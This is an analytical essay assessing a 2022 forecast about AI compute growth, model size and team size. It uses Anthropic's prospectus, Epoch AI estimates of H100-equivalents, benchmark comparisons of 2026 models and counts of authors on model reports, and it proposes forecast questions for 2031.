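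These figures come from a preliminary prospectus, and Anthropic warns on its cover that the information is incomplete and may change. They are still much better evidence than leaks, and can be used to check them. The technology news site The Information had reported that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, only 7% below the prospectus figure, though the two may not cover exactly the same costs.

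### OpenAI's spending

The accuracy of that leak matters because the figures for OpenAI still come from press reports and the company's own statements. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale and has not published its accounts. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. On these figures, its spending grew 2.4-fold in 2025 and will grow about threefold in 2026 if it carries out the plan.

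You's estimate of OpenAI's growth is about threefold a year, slower than Anthropic's fourfold. But OpenAI started from a larger base and is probably still adding more dollars. OpenAI plans an increase of about $34 billion for 2026, compared with about $21 billion at Anthropic if Anthropic's fourth quarter matches its third.

The two companies' totals also differ in what they include. Both let cloud companies sell access to their models. Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales and counts all the revenue as its own. Before 2026, OpenAI received a fifth of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and did not pay for the computing. Epoch AI thinks the choice of accounting method could change estimates of either company's compute by 10% to 25%. That could affect which company ranks higher, but it is too little to affect a growth rate of threefold or fourfold a year.

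### From dollars to chips

Spending can rise without any increase in computing, as partly happened in Anthropic's third quarter. Computing can also grow faster than spending when chips improve. Epoch AI therefore converts each developer's capacity into a common unit, the H100-equivalent.

Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers, which are good enough for much of AI. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100 equivalents by dividing their rated 8-bit speed by the H100's. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion operations a second, so it counts as 0.66 of an H100. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about 2.5.

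OpenAI does not publish a count of its chips, but it has disclosed that its computing used 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate how many chips OpenAI had. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so one megawatt runs about 690 H100s. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does much more computation, so a megawatt of GB200s is equivalent to about 1,210 H100s. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, with a short delay for installation. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number lies between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

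OpenAI's growth in 2025 then depends on the unit.

| Measure of OpenAI's compute | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending during the year | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4-fold |
| Electrical power at the end of the year | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | 3.2-fold |
| H100-equivalents at the end of the year | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5-fold |

Power grew more slowly than H100-equivalents because the new chips perform more operations per watt. Spending grew even more slowly, partly because the new chips also cost less per operation and partly because a yearly total includes the months before the fleet reached its December size.

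The 4.5-fold figure is the least certain of the three. Epoch AI also used OpenAI's spending and rental prices at the time to estimate the number of chips. This gave 506,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2024, about a third higher than the estimate from power, and 1.64 million for the end of 2025, very close to the estimate from power. The spending-based estimates imply 3.2-fold growth in 2025.

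Anthropic's fleet appears to have grown even faster, from 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later. But Epoch AI calculated the first figure from Anthropic's reported spending and based the second mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much data-centre capacity it thought Anthropic had. OpenAI was guessing about a competitor and had an interest in the answer, so the 5.7-fold increase is weaker evidence than the company accounts.

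No comparable accounts exist for the other large developers. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get their compute from parent companies that use the same kinds of chip for many other purposes. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but the true figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million. It puts Meta's laboratory at about 1 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at about 0.6 million.

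### Chip sales as a check

Chip makers' sales provide a way to check this growth without relying on what AI developers choose to disclose. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew faster in 2023, when sales surged.

OpenAI's capacity has grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so it must be using a rising share of new chips. That share can still rise, because Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and OpenAI, which relies mostly on Nvidia, was using the equivalent of about an eighth of them. But a laboratory cannot outgrow the chip supply indefinitely, so growth of threefold or fourfold a year must eventually slow towards the industry's rate unless chip production accelerates.

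Quarterly sales can be erratic. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the computing power it shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

The H100-equivalent has a weakness too, because it measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic. An AI agent working through a long task also needs the chip to hold a lot of text in memory and read it back quickly. Epoch AI therefore built a second measure that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each includes 262,000 tokens (fragments of words) of earlier text. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's installed capacity grew 2.6-fold in 8-bit operations but 4.6-fold on the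 second measure.

The Russian news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) attributes most of the gap to Nvidia's newest chips. One GB300 can serve eight times as many of these requests as the older H200, although its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. However, the 4.6-fold figure describes potential performance. When Epoch AI tested the GB300 with the model Kimi K3, the chip reached about half the throughput the formula predicted.

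The 8-bit count is more relevant to claims about building models because it is closer to what training requires. The newer measure mostly reflects the capacity to serve customers and run agents, though this distinction is getting harder to maintain as laboratories use agents for research.

### Where the compute goes

Most of the growth in Anthropic's compute spending has gone to training, research and its own use of Claude, rather than to serving customers. Tom's Hardware took the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 and subtracted $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and $0.64 billion, its highest estimate, for free users. This leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for Anthropic's internal uses. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 leaves $1.20 billion, or just over half.

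Anthropic's compute for research and internal use grew almost fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold. Revenue grew 14-fold in the same period, so customers were paying far more for each dollar of computing they used. Anthropic was also short of capacity and could presumably have served more customers by doing less research.

Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose the split, so the 66% is an outside estimate. It is also too broad a measure of research compute, because it includes everything that Anthropic's staff do with Claude, even a lawyer's use of it to summarise a contract. *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, in Dagens PS, cites the *Financial Times* for a similar split, with about a quarter of the capacity going to paying customers, but it attributes all the rest to research and training.

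OpenAI, by contrast, divided its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its research compute must still have grown, because half of the $16.3 billion it spent on compute in 2025 is more than $8 billion, which exceeds its entire compute bill for 2024.

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Epoch AI compared these with Anthropic's 2025 figures, as reported by The Information.

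| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion, with internal use | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
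| Zhipu AI, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The smaller companies devote a larger share to research mainly because they have fewer customers to serve, but they spend far less in dollars. At an annual rate, Anthropic spent about 22 times as much on research compute as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Zhipu AI. Habryka's small team would have to overcome this gap with better ideas or better tools.

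Research compute also divides into experiments and final training runs. Most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments in 2024, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other laboratories. This seems to contradict the news report that Whitfill and Wu relied on, which put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of its training compute. The two sources may be using "training" differently. A company can count every large run as training, including trial runs and runs for models it never releases, whereas Epoch AI separates out the final runs. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI could run many more frontier-sized experiments than Whitfill and Wu assumed.

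### The size of one training run

Final training runs use a minority of research compute, so a company can quadruple its compute budget without using much more to train any single model. It may instead run more experiments or train more models. Estimating the growth in training compute per model therefore requires separate evidence.

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute in two ways. The first uses the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns, and the number of tokens of text it trains on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so a model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The second multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the length of the run and the fraction of the rated speed that the chips achieve.

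Epoch AI used such estimates to show that the training compute of frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. If that rate had held from May 2022, when Christiano wrote his list, to December 2026, the largest runs would now use about 600 to 1,600 times as much compute as they did then.

Nobody outside the laboratories can confirm that it did. Most closed models released in 2026, meaning those that the developer keeps on its own servers, have no public estimate of training compute, because their developers do not disclose the number of parameters, training tokens or chips. Many models also go through a long second stage of training in which they practise tasks and learn from the results. They generate much of the text for this stage themselves, so an estimate based on the size of the original text collection would miss part of the compute.

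The size of a developer's fleet does not determine how much compute goes into a single training run. If OpenAI had put a tenth of its capacity at the end of 2025 into one run for 90 days, with the chips working at a third of their rated speed, the run would have used about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. With the whole fleet, it would have used ten times as much. A developer may choose the smaller run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

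METR's 2026 review of Anthropic provides some indirect evidence about training compute. After studying the company's internal data for about 11 weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was confident that growth in training compute was not the reason, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. That would be surprising if Anthropic had put most of its extra spending into much larger training runs, but it is compatible with training compute growing at its old pace or more slowly. Anthropic redacted parts of the report, and METR did not give a growth rate that could extend the series beyond 2024.

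### Was the forecast right?

On the most natural reading, Christiano was right that compute budgets would keep growing. OpenAI's budget has grown about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold, and disclosures about electrical power and chip makers' sales also indicate growth. This is very unlikely to change in the five months left before May 2027, because Anthropic would have to cut its spending by about 99% just to return to its 2023 level.

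The claim also holds for research compute, but the evidence is weaker because it covers only two of the five largest developers, and the conclusion depends on how one treats Anthropic's internal use of Claude. For the training compute of single models, the claim was true until 2024 but is unproven for the period since.

The forecast deserves only modest credit because it set no threshold. Growth of 10% a year, far slower than the actual rate, would also have made it true. The actual growth was fast enough to be evidence against predictions that compute would become less important after 2022. It does not show that spending more was the best way to improve models, since companies may have bought more compute than they needed.

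### A question for December 2031

Anthropic's accounts now make a precise version of the claim possible: *For the nine months from January to September 2031, will Anthropic report compute and infrastructure costs of at least $188 billion, in 2026 dollars?*

The baseline is the $18.8 billion that Anthropic reported for the same nine months of 2026. The final version of the prospectus is the best source for this figure, since Anthropic had amended the document at least three times by its *S-1/A-3*. The 2031 figure would come from the quarterly report that a listed American company normally files in November, in time for a decision in December. If the rules by then require only half-yearly reports, the first half of 2031 can be used instead, with a baseline of $8.95 billion and a threshold of $89.5 billion.

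The threshold is ten times the baseline, which requires growth of 58% a year for five years. Recent growth is too fast to use as the threshold, because if spending quadrupled every year for another five years, the nine-month figure would reach $19 trillion, more than half of annual US GDP. A tenfold increase would still be rapid, and it would require spending well beyond the purchases Anthropic has already committed to.

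If Anthropic merges with another company, fails, or changes what it counts as compute, the forecaster should use the latest estimate Epoch AI has published by 31 December 2031, or cancel the question if there is none. What Anthropic counts could change because it has begun to lease equipment, and lease accounting can move part of the cost into interest payments.

A question about one company's spending in dollars can also mislead if prices change or the company falls behind its competitors. A second question avoids both problems: *Will Epoch AI's estimates for December 2030 show the five largest AI developers using at least 184 million H100-equivalents between them?* That threshold is thirty times the total of 6.1 million for the five developers that Epoch AI covered in December 2025, so capacity would have to almost double every year to reach it. The question should define an H100-equivalent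 as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, in case Epoch AI has moved to another unit by then.

Training compute per model is not yet suitable for a five-year forecast question, because growth by 2031 can't be measured without a reliable figure for the largest models of 2026.

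## Whether the largest models still lead, from comparisons of released models

Christiano's claim that big models would still matter most needs its own evidence, because a developer with a growing compute budget doesn't have to train bigger models. The claim also needs a definition of "big", which researchers use for at least three properties of a model.

### What "big" can mean

The oldest measure of a model's size is its number of parameters. Another is training compute, which is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. A third is the cost of running the model, which customers see as a price per token or per task.

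Consider two hypothetical models. Model A has 100 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens, while model B has 50 billion parameters and trains on 8 trillion tokens. B uses twice as much training compute as A despite having half as many parameters. Generating a token with B takes about half as much compute, because compute per token rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. But if B reasons at length and writes ten times as many tokens per answer, its answers take about five times as much compute as A's.

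Even the parameter count can be ambiguous, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters (the "35B") and uses about 3 billion of them per token (the "A3B").

### The best models shrank after GPT-4

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, traced the growth of OpenAI's models from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. If that trend had continued, the best models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

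Neither company publishes these numbers, so Erdil worked from prices and speeds. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, which produced at most about 55 tokens a second. GPT-4o cost $10 and produced 100 to 150 tokens a second. Erdil modelled what it would cost to run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on Nvidia's H200 chips, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, give or take a factor of two. The estimate of 400 billion parameters for Claude is weaker because it depends on Anthropic charging well above cost. At Claude's speed and price, a very efficient operator could perhaps have served the original GPT-4 without a loss.

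The smaller models also scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-4 has a score of 126.2, GPT-4o 128.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0. Meta's Llama models show the same pattern, and their sizes don't have to be estimated because Meta publishes their parameter counts. Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024 with 8 billion parameters, scored 116.3. Llama 2 70B, nine months older and almost nine times the size, scored 113.6.

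Among models built with the same methods, larger ones still scored higher. Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same day in July 2024. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 115.4, the 70-billion model 125.5 and the 405-billion model 129.0.

Erdil attributes the shrinking mainly to demand. A developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it. When demand jumped after ChatGPT and GPT-4, it made sense to train smaller models on more text than would be ideal if training were the only cost. Researchers had also discovered in 2022 that the earlier rule of thumb recommended too many parameters and too little text, but correcting this could shrink models only once.

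Developers also used *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a larger one, for example by training on text the larger one generated. Erdil thinks both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably made this way. If so, developers still needed large models to make the small ones that customers used.

Erdil expected models to stop shrinking. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. Developers have kept parameter counts secret, so neither forecast has a clear result.

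### GPT-4.5 and the cheaper recipe

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, according to tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. GPT-4.5's tokens cost 10 to 15 times as much as GPT-4o's, according to the technical notes in *GPT 4.5*.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, a record for a model without special training in reasoning, but the company's reasoning model o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and would have seen that as a disaster.

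GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored 150.0, 12 points more than GPT-4.5, probably with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to changes in post-training, the stage after pre-training. For reasoning models, much of that stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a maths or coding problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that succeeded.

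Developers had typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match what previously took $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

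OpenAI could have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the problems to train on and the compute for experiments, because each trial takes longer on a larger model and competitors were close behind. GPT-5's smaller training run may therefore be due to time pressure as much as to any limit on the benefits of size.

GPT-4.5 wasn't a failure of scale either. Tmychow used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its compute predicted. Applying a trend from Meta's models to OpenAI's is risky, but the result fits Epoch AI's explanation that GPT-4.5 was outperformed because OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve models.

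The saving should not last, because post-training was cheap only while there was little of it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending of $2 million would reach $200 million in eight months, as much as GPT-4.5's pre-training in the illustration. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, but outsiders can't yet check this.

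GPT-5 does little to support the case for small teams. Epoch AI's comparison of it with GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. Counting experiments, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5, because the company's spending on research compute was rising so fast.

### Expensive and cheap models in 2026

Developers don't disclose their models' sizes, but they publish prices, and most sell several models at once. The scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 data can be used to compare models from the same company.

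| Developer and date | Top of the range | Cheaper or smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | GPT-5: 150.0 | GPT-5 mini: 145.9; GPT-5 nano: 141.1 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 161.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra: 158.9; GPT-5.6 Luna: 156.2 |
| Anthropic, June–July 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 162.5 | Claude Opus 5: 161.6; Claude Sonnet 5: 155.9 |
| Thinking Machines, July 2026 | Inkling: 148.7 | Inkling-Small: 150.2 |
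| Google, February and August 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 154.6 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 157.1 |

The top models led at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Fable's lead over Opus was well within the margin of error, and Opus costs half as much (iClarified, *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5 With Near-Fable Intelligence at Half the Cost*, 2026). Inkling-Small's lead over its larger counterpart is also too small to be reliable. Google's cheaper model came out six months after the expensive one, so that comparison partly reflects improvements in methods over that time.

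OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, a new top model above the Sol line. In September, Epoch AI gave it 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra 167 to 164.

Both companies updated their top models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, pairing new, record-high benchmarks*), twice the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic says Fable is more accurate than Opus on almost every benchmark task (TechRadar, *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*), but it still recommends Opus for everyday work. Developers can also have smaller Claude models do most of a job and consult Fable only when they get stuck (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic just launched its most powerful Claude ahead of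 its IPO*).

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient model for everyday work. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, Sol scored within half a percentage point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

The most expensive models were still the best overall. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two on the index. Epoch AI also gave them and four other models tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

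Running costs are a much worse guide to model size when the models come from different developers. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at about 5% of the cost per task. The comparison isn't quite even, because Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, and only Fable ran at its maximum reasoning setting. But a twentyfold cost difference between two top models clearly can't measure their relative size.

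eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* adds that the cost of a task depends on the prompt, the amount of reasoning, the reuse of stored text and the software around the model. A better model can also finish sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on a test of computer use at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How long the lead lasts

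Cheaper models now catch up with a company's older top models within months. In each pair compared, the cheaper model and the older top model score within a point of each other.

| Model from a cheaper line | Earlier model with a similar score | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 16 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 5 months |
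| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 2.5 months |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 1.5 months |

Close matches like these show how quickly a cheaper model can catch up, but not how long it usually takes. GPT-5.4 mini, released seven months after GPT-5, was still slightly behind it. By the time a cheaper model catches up with a company's old top model, the company has often released a better one.

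Another measure is how far competitors' *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models. An open-weight model's lag is the time since a closed model first scored at least as high on the index. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on 16 July 2026. The first closed model to reach that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so the lag was 4.4 months.

| Open-weight model | Score | First closed model to reach it | Lag in months |
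|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 |

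Each lag is a rough estimate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7, which would mean a lag of about seven months, to 159.7, which would mean about three. The lag also depends on the skill being measured. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities.

Open-weight models can be large. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was about as large as Erdil estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be. These lags therefore mostly show how closely less wealthy developers can follow the frontier. Habryka expected many small groups to stay within twelve months of it. These developers do, but they still spend far more than a team of ten could.

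Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that open models small enough to run on a personal computer matched frontier capabilities in less than a year. The index shows a similar lag for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which scored 145.0 in April 2026, a year after OpenAI's o3 had passed that level.

### The case that small models will catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the gap will eventually close even if rich developers keep multiplying their spending. It compares a frontier developer with a "meek" one that spends the same $1,000 on every model it trains. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year. The frontier developer also raises its spending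 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold.

They measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the floor on the loss, however much compute is used. Because the exponent is small, ten times as much compute removes only 30% of the loss above that floor.

If both developers start with 100 units of loss above the floor, then after a year the meek developer has 81 left and the frontier developer has 66, a gap of 15. The gap peaks at 24 after 3.3 years. It falls to 10 after ten years, even though the frontier developer is by then spending over 300,000 times as much as the meek one, and to about 1 after 20 years. A developer that had kept spending what GPT-4 cost in March 2023 would have been furthest behind around the middle of 2026. Gundlach and colleagues note that an older estimate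 of the exponent puts the peak at about ten years.

The argument assumes that both developers benefit equally from new algorithms, that models learn from a fixed body of human text, and that predicting text well is a good measure of ability. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning or to models trained on their own output. Competition is another difficulty, because a tiny advantage can be enough to win. The paper's data were also inconclusive. Cheap models were getting closer to the best ones on an exam-style benchmark, but the gap looked constant or growing when the researchers compared models by parameter count.

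The best reply is *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group at MIT. The paper proves that the gap must close on any measure with a maximum, such as an exam marked out of 100, because both developers keep improving until neither has much room left. On a measure without a maximum, given some mild conditions, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly.

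Two models can converge in accuracy while diverging in the length of task they can complete. If an agent fails whenever it gets any step wrong, a 1% error rate per step gives it an even chance of completing a 69-step task. A rival with a 0.5% error rate has the same chance at 138 steps. If both cut their error rates tenfold, those lengths rise to about 690 and 1,390 steps. The gap in accuracy per step shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.05, while the gap in task length grows from 69 steps to about 690.

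The right measure depends on the customer. Someone who checks an agent's code every few hours mostly cares about accuracy within that time and will eventually find a cheap model good enough, while someone who wants to leave the agent alone for as long as possible will keep paying for the best one. Scores on scales that combine many benchmarks, like Epoch AI's index, seem to rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. On such a scale, a developer with a fixed budget falls further behind every year.

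The reply also has limits. Fogelson and colleagues' framework doesn't cover contests in which the best model takes the whole prize, however small its lead. Frontier developers may keep their best methods secret, which would slow other developers down. And a proof about the distant future can't be used to predict who will lead in 2031, since the gap can widen for years before it closes.

### Judging the claim by each meaning

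Measured by parameter count, the largest models did not lead for part of the period. By mid-2024, the best models were probably several times smaller than GPT-4. They may have grown since, but without published parameter counts, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the largest models now lead.

The evidence on training compute is mixed. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so the model trained with the most compute does not always lead. Epoch AI also noted in 2025 that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. But when the methods stayed the same, as with the Llama models, more compute still gave better results.

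The claim that the largest models still lead is best supported when models are compared by running cost, at least within a single company. OpenAI's and Anthropic's most expensive models led their cheaper ones throughout 2026, though sometimes by very little and only for a few months.

Christiano made the claim while arguing that ten people could not catch up with a large project. That argument depends less on whether the winning model was the biggest ever than on whether a small project could have produced it. GPT-5 drew on billions of dollars of research compute, so the claim was right for the purposes of his argument. It was wrong if it meant that the model with the most parameters would always win.

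### Asking again in 2031

Prices make a forecast possible even if developers keep the sizes secret: *On 1 December 2031, will the most expensive model sold by at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also be that company's best on the Epoch Capabilities Index?*

The question should cover only models that a company has released in the previous twelve months and sells to any business. Otherwise an old, expensive model could lose just because of its age, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. "Most expensive" should mean the highest standard price per output token rather than the highest cost per task, which also rises when a model reasons for longer. Fast modes should not count, since Anthropic charges double for faster answers from the same model, Fable 5.2. If two models have the same price, the better one counts, and a company that sells only one model does not count towards the two. If Epoch AI has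 stopped publishing its index, the forecaster can use the overall index from Artificial Analysis, which also compares models.

The largest models will probably still lead at the end of 2026, because of Fable and Astra. If they no longer lead in 2031, that would suggest that cheap models had caught up permanently or that price had stopped tracking capability.

The open-weight lag tests more directly whether less wealthy developers are catching up: *On 1 December 2031, will the best open-weight model on the index have been released at least nine months after the first closed model with an equal or higher score?* The threshold is about twice Kimi K3's lag, so ordinary noise in the scores is unlikely to change the answer.

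## How large the teams have become, from author lists and staff counts

Contributor lists and headcounts have both grown steeply since May 2022. They give a better idea of how many people built a model than prices or benchmark scores do, but they don't directly measure how many people it takes to compete, which is what Christiano was arguing about.

### The names on the reports

In *When a Paper Has 1000 Authors*, Guo, Song and Zhang (2025) counted the names on 17 reports that developers published between February 2023 and June 2025. Where a report distinguishes its main authors from other contributors, they counted the two groups separately. The table combines ten of their counts with the author counts of four other papers.

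| Model and developer | Date of report | People named | Core authors, if separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI | February 2019 | 6 | |
| GPT-3, OpenAI | May 2020 | 31 | |
| PaLM, Google | April 2022 | 67 | |
| Llama 1, Meta | February 2023 | 14 | 5 |
| Llama 2, Meta | July 2023 | 68 | 2 |
| Qwen 1, Alibaba | September 2023 | 47 | |
| Gemini 1, Google | December 2023 | 1,361 | 714 |
| Gemini 1.5, Google | March 2024 | 1,138 | 689 |
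| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 157 | |
| Llama 3, Meta | July 2024 | 559 | 236 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 143 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 194 | 18 |
| Qwen 3, Alibaba | May 2025 | 178 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5, Google | July 2025 | more than 3,000 | |

The GPT-3 paper lists 31 authors, a number between Christiano's "fewer than ten" and the 60 people Habryka remembered. Less than three years later, OpenAI's list for GPT-4 had 290 names by Davis's count, about nine times as many.

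PaLM was Google's most capable language model when Christiano wrote his forecast. Google's author lists grew about 45-fold between PaLM and Gemini 2.5, and Meta's grew 40-fold in 17 months. Alibaba's nearly quadrupled in 20 months, while DeepSeek's stayed between 143 and 194 names.

Very long author lists are still unusual. Of the 17 reports that Guo and colleagues counted, only the two on Gemini and the one on Llama 3 have more than 200 authors. The seven reports left out of the table, most of them on models that generate video, have between 31 and 155.

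### Why author lists mislead

Developers have no common rule for deciding who is an author. Meta named two core authors for Llama 2 and 236 for Llama 3 a year later, but its core team can't have grown 118-fold. Guo and colleagues counted all 143 people on DeepSeek-V3 as core authors, presumably because the report did not single anyone out. A month later, DeepSeek named 18 core contributors to R1.

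Reports also differ in how much work they cover. Meta's Llama 3 paper describes three model sizes and experiments with images, video and speech, so its list includes people who never worked on the main language model. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists data annotators and business and compliance staff separately, and the total depends on whether one counts them, as it does for the lawyers in the GPT-4 credits. Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4 name only the company as author.

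Even an accurate author list shows only how many people contributed, not how much work each did. If each of the 1,361 people listed on the Gemini report had spent six weeks (an invented figure) on the model, their combined work would have been 157 person-years, less than a team of 194 working on it full-time for a year.

Staff also have a reason to want author credit, because universities and companies often judge researchers by how many times other papers cite their work. The first Gemini report had 4,612 citations by July 2025, and on the usual measures each of its 1,361 authors gets credit for all of them. One such measure is the h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has at least h papers with at least h citations each. A paper counts equally toward a researcher's h-index whether they led the project or joined it for a month.

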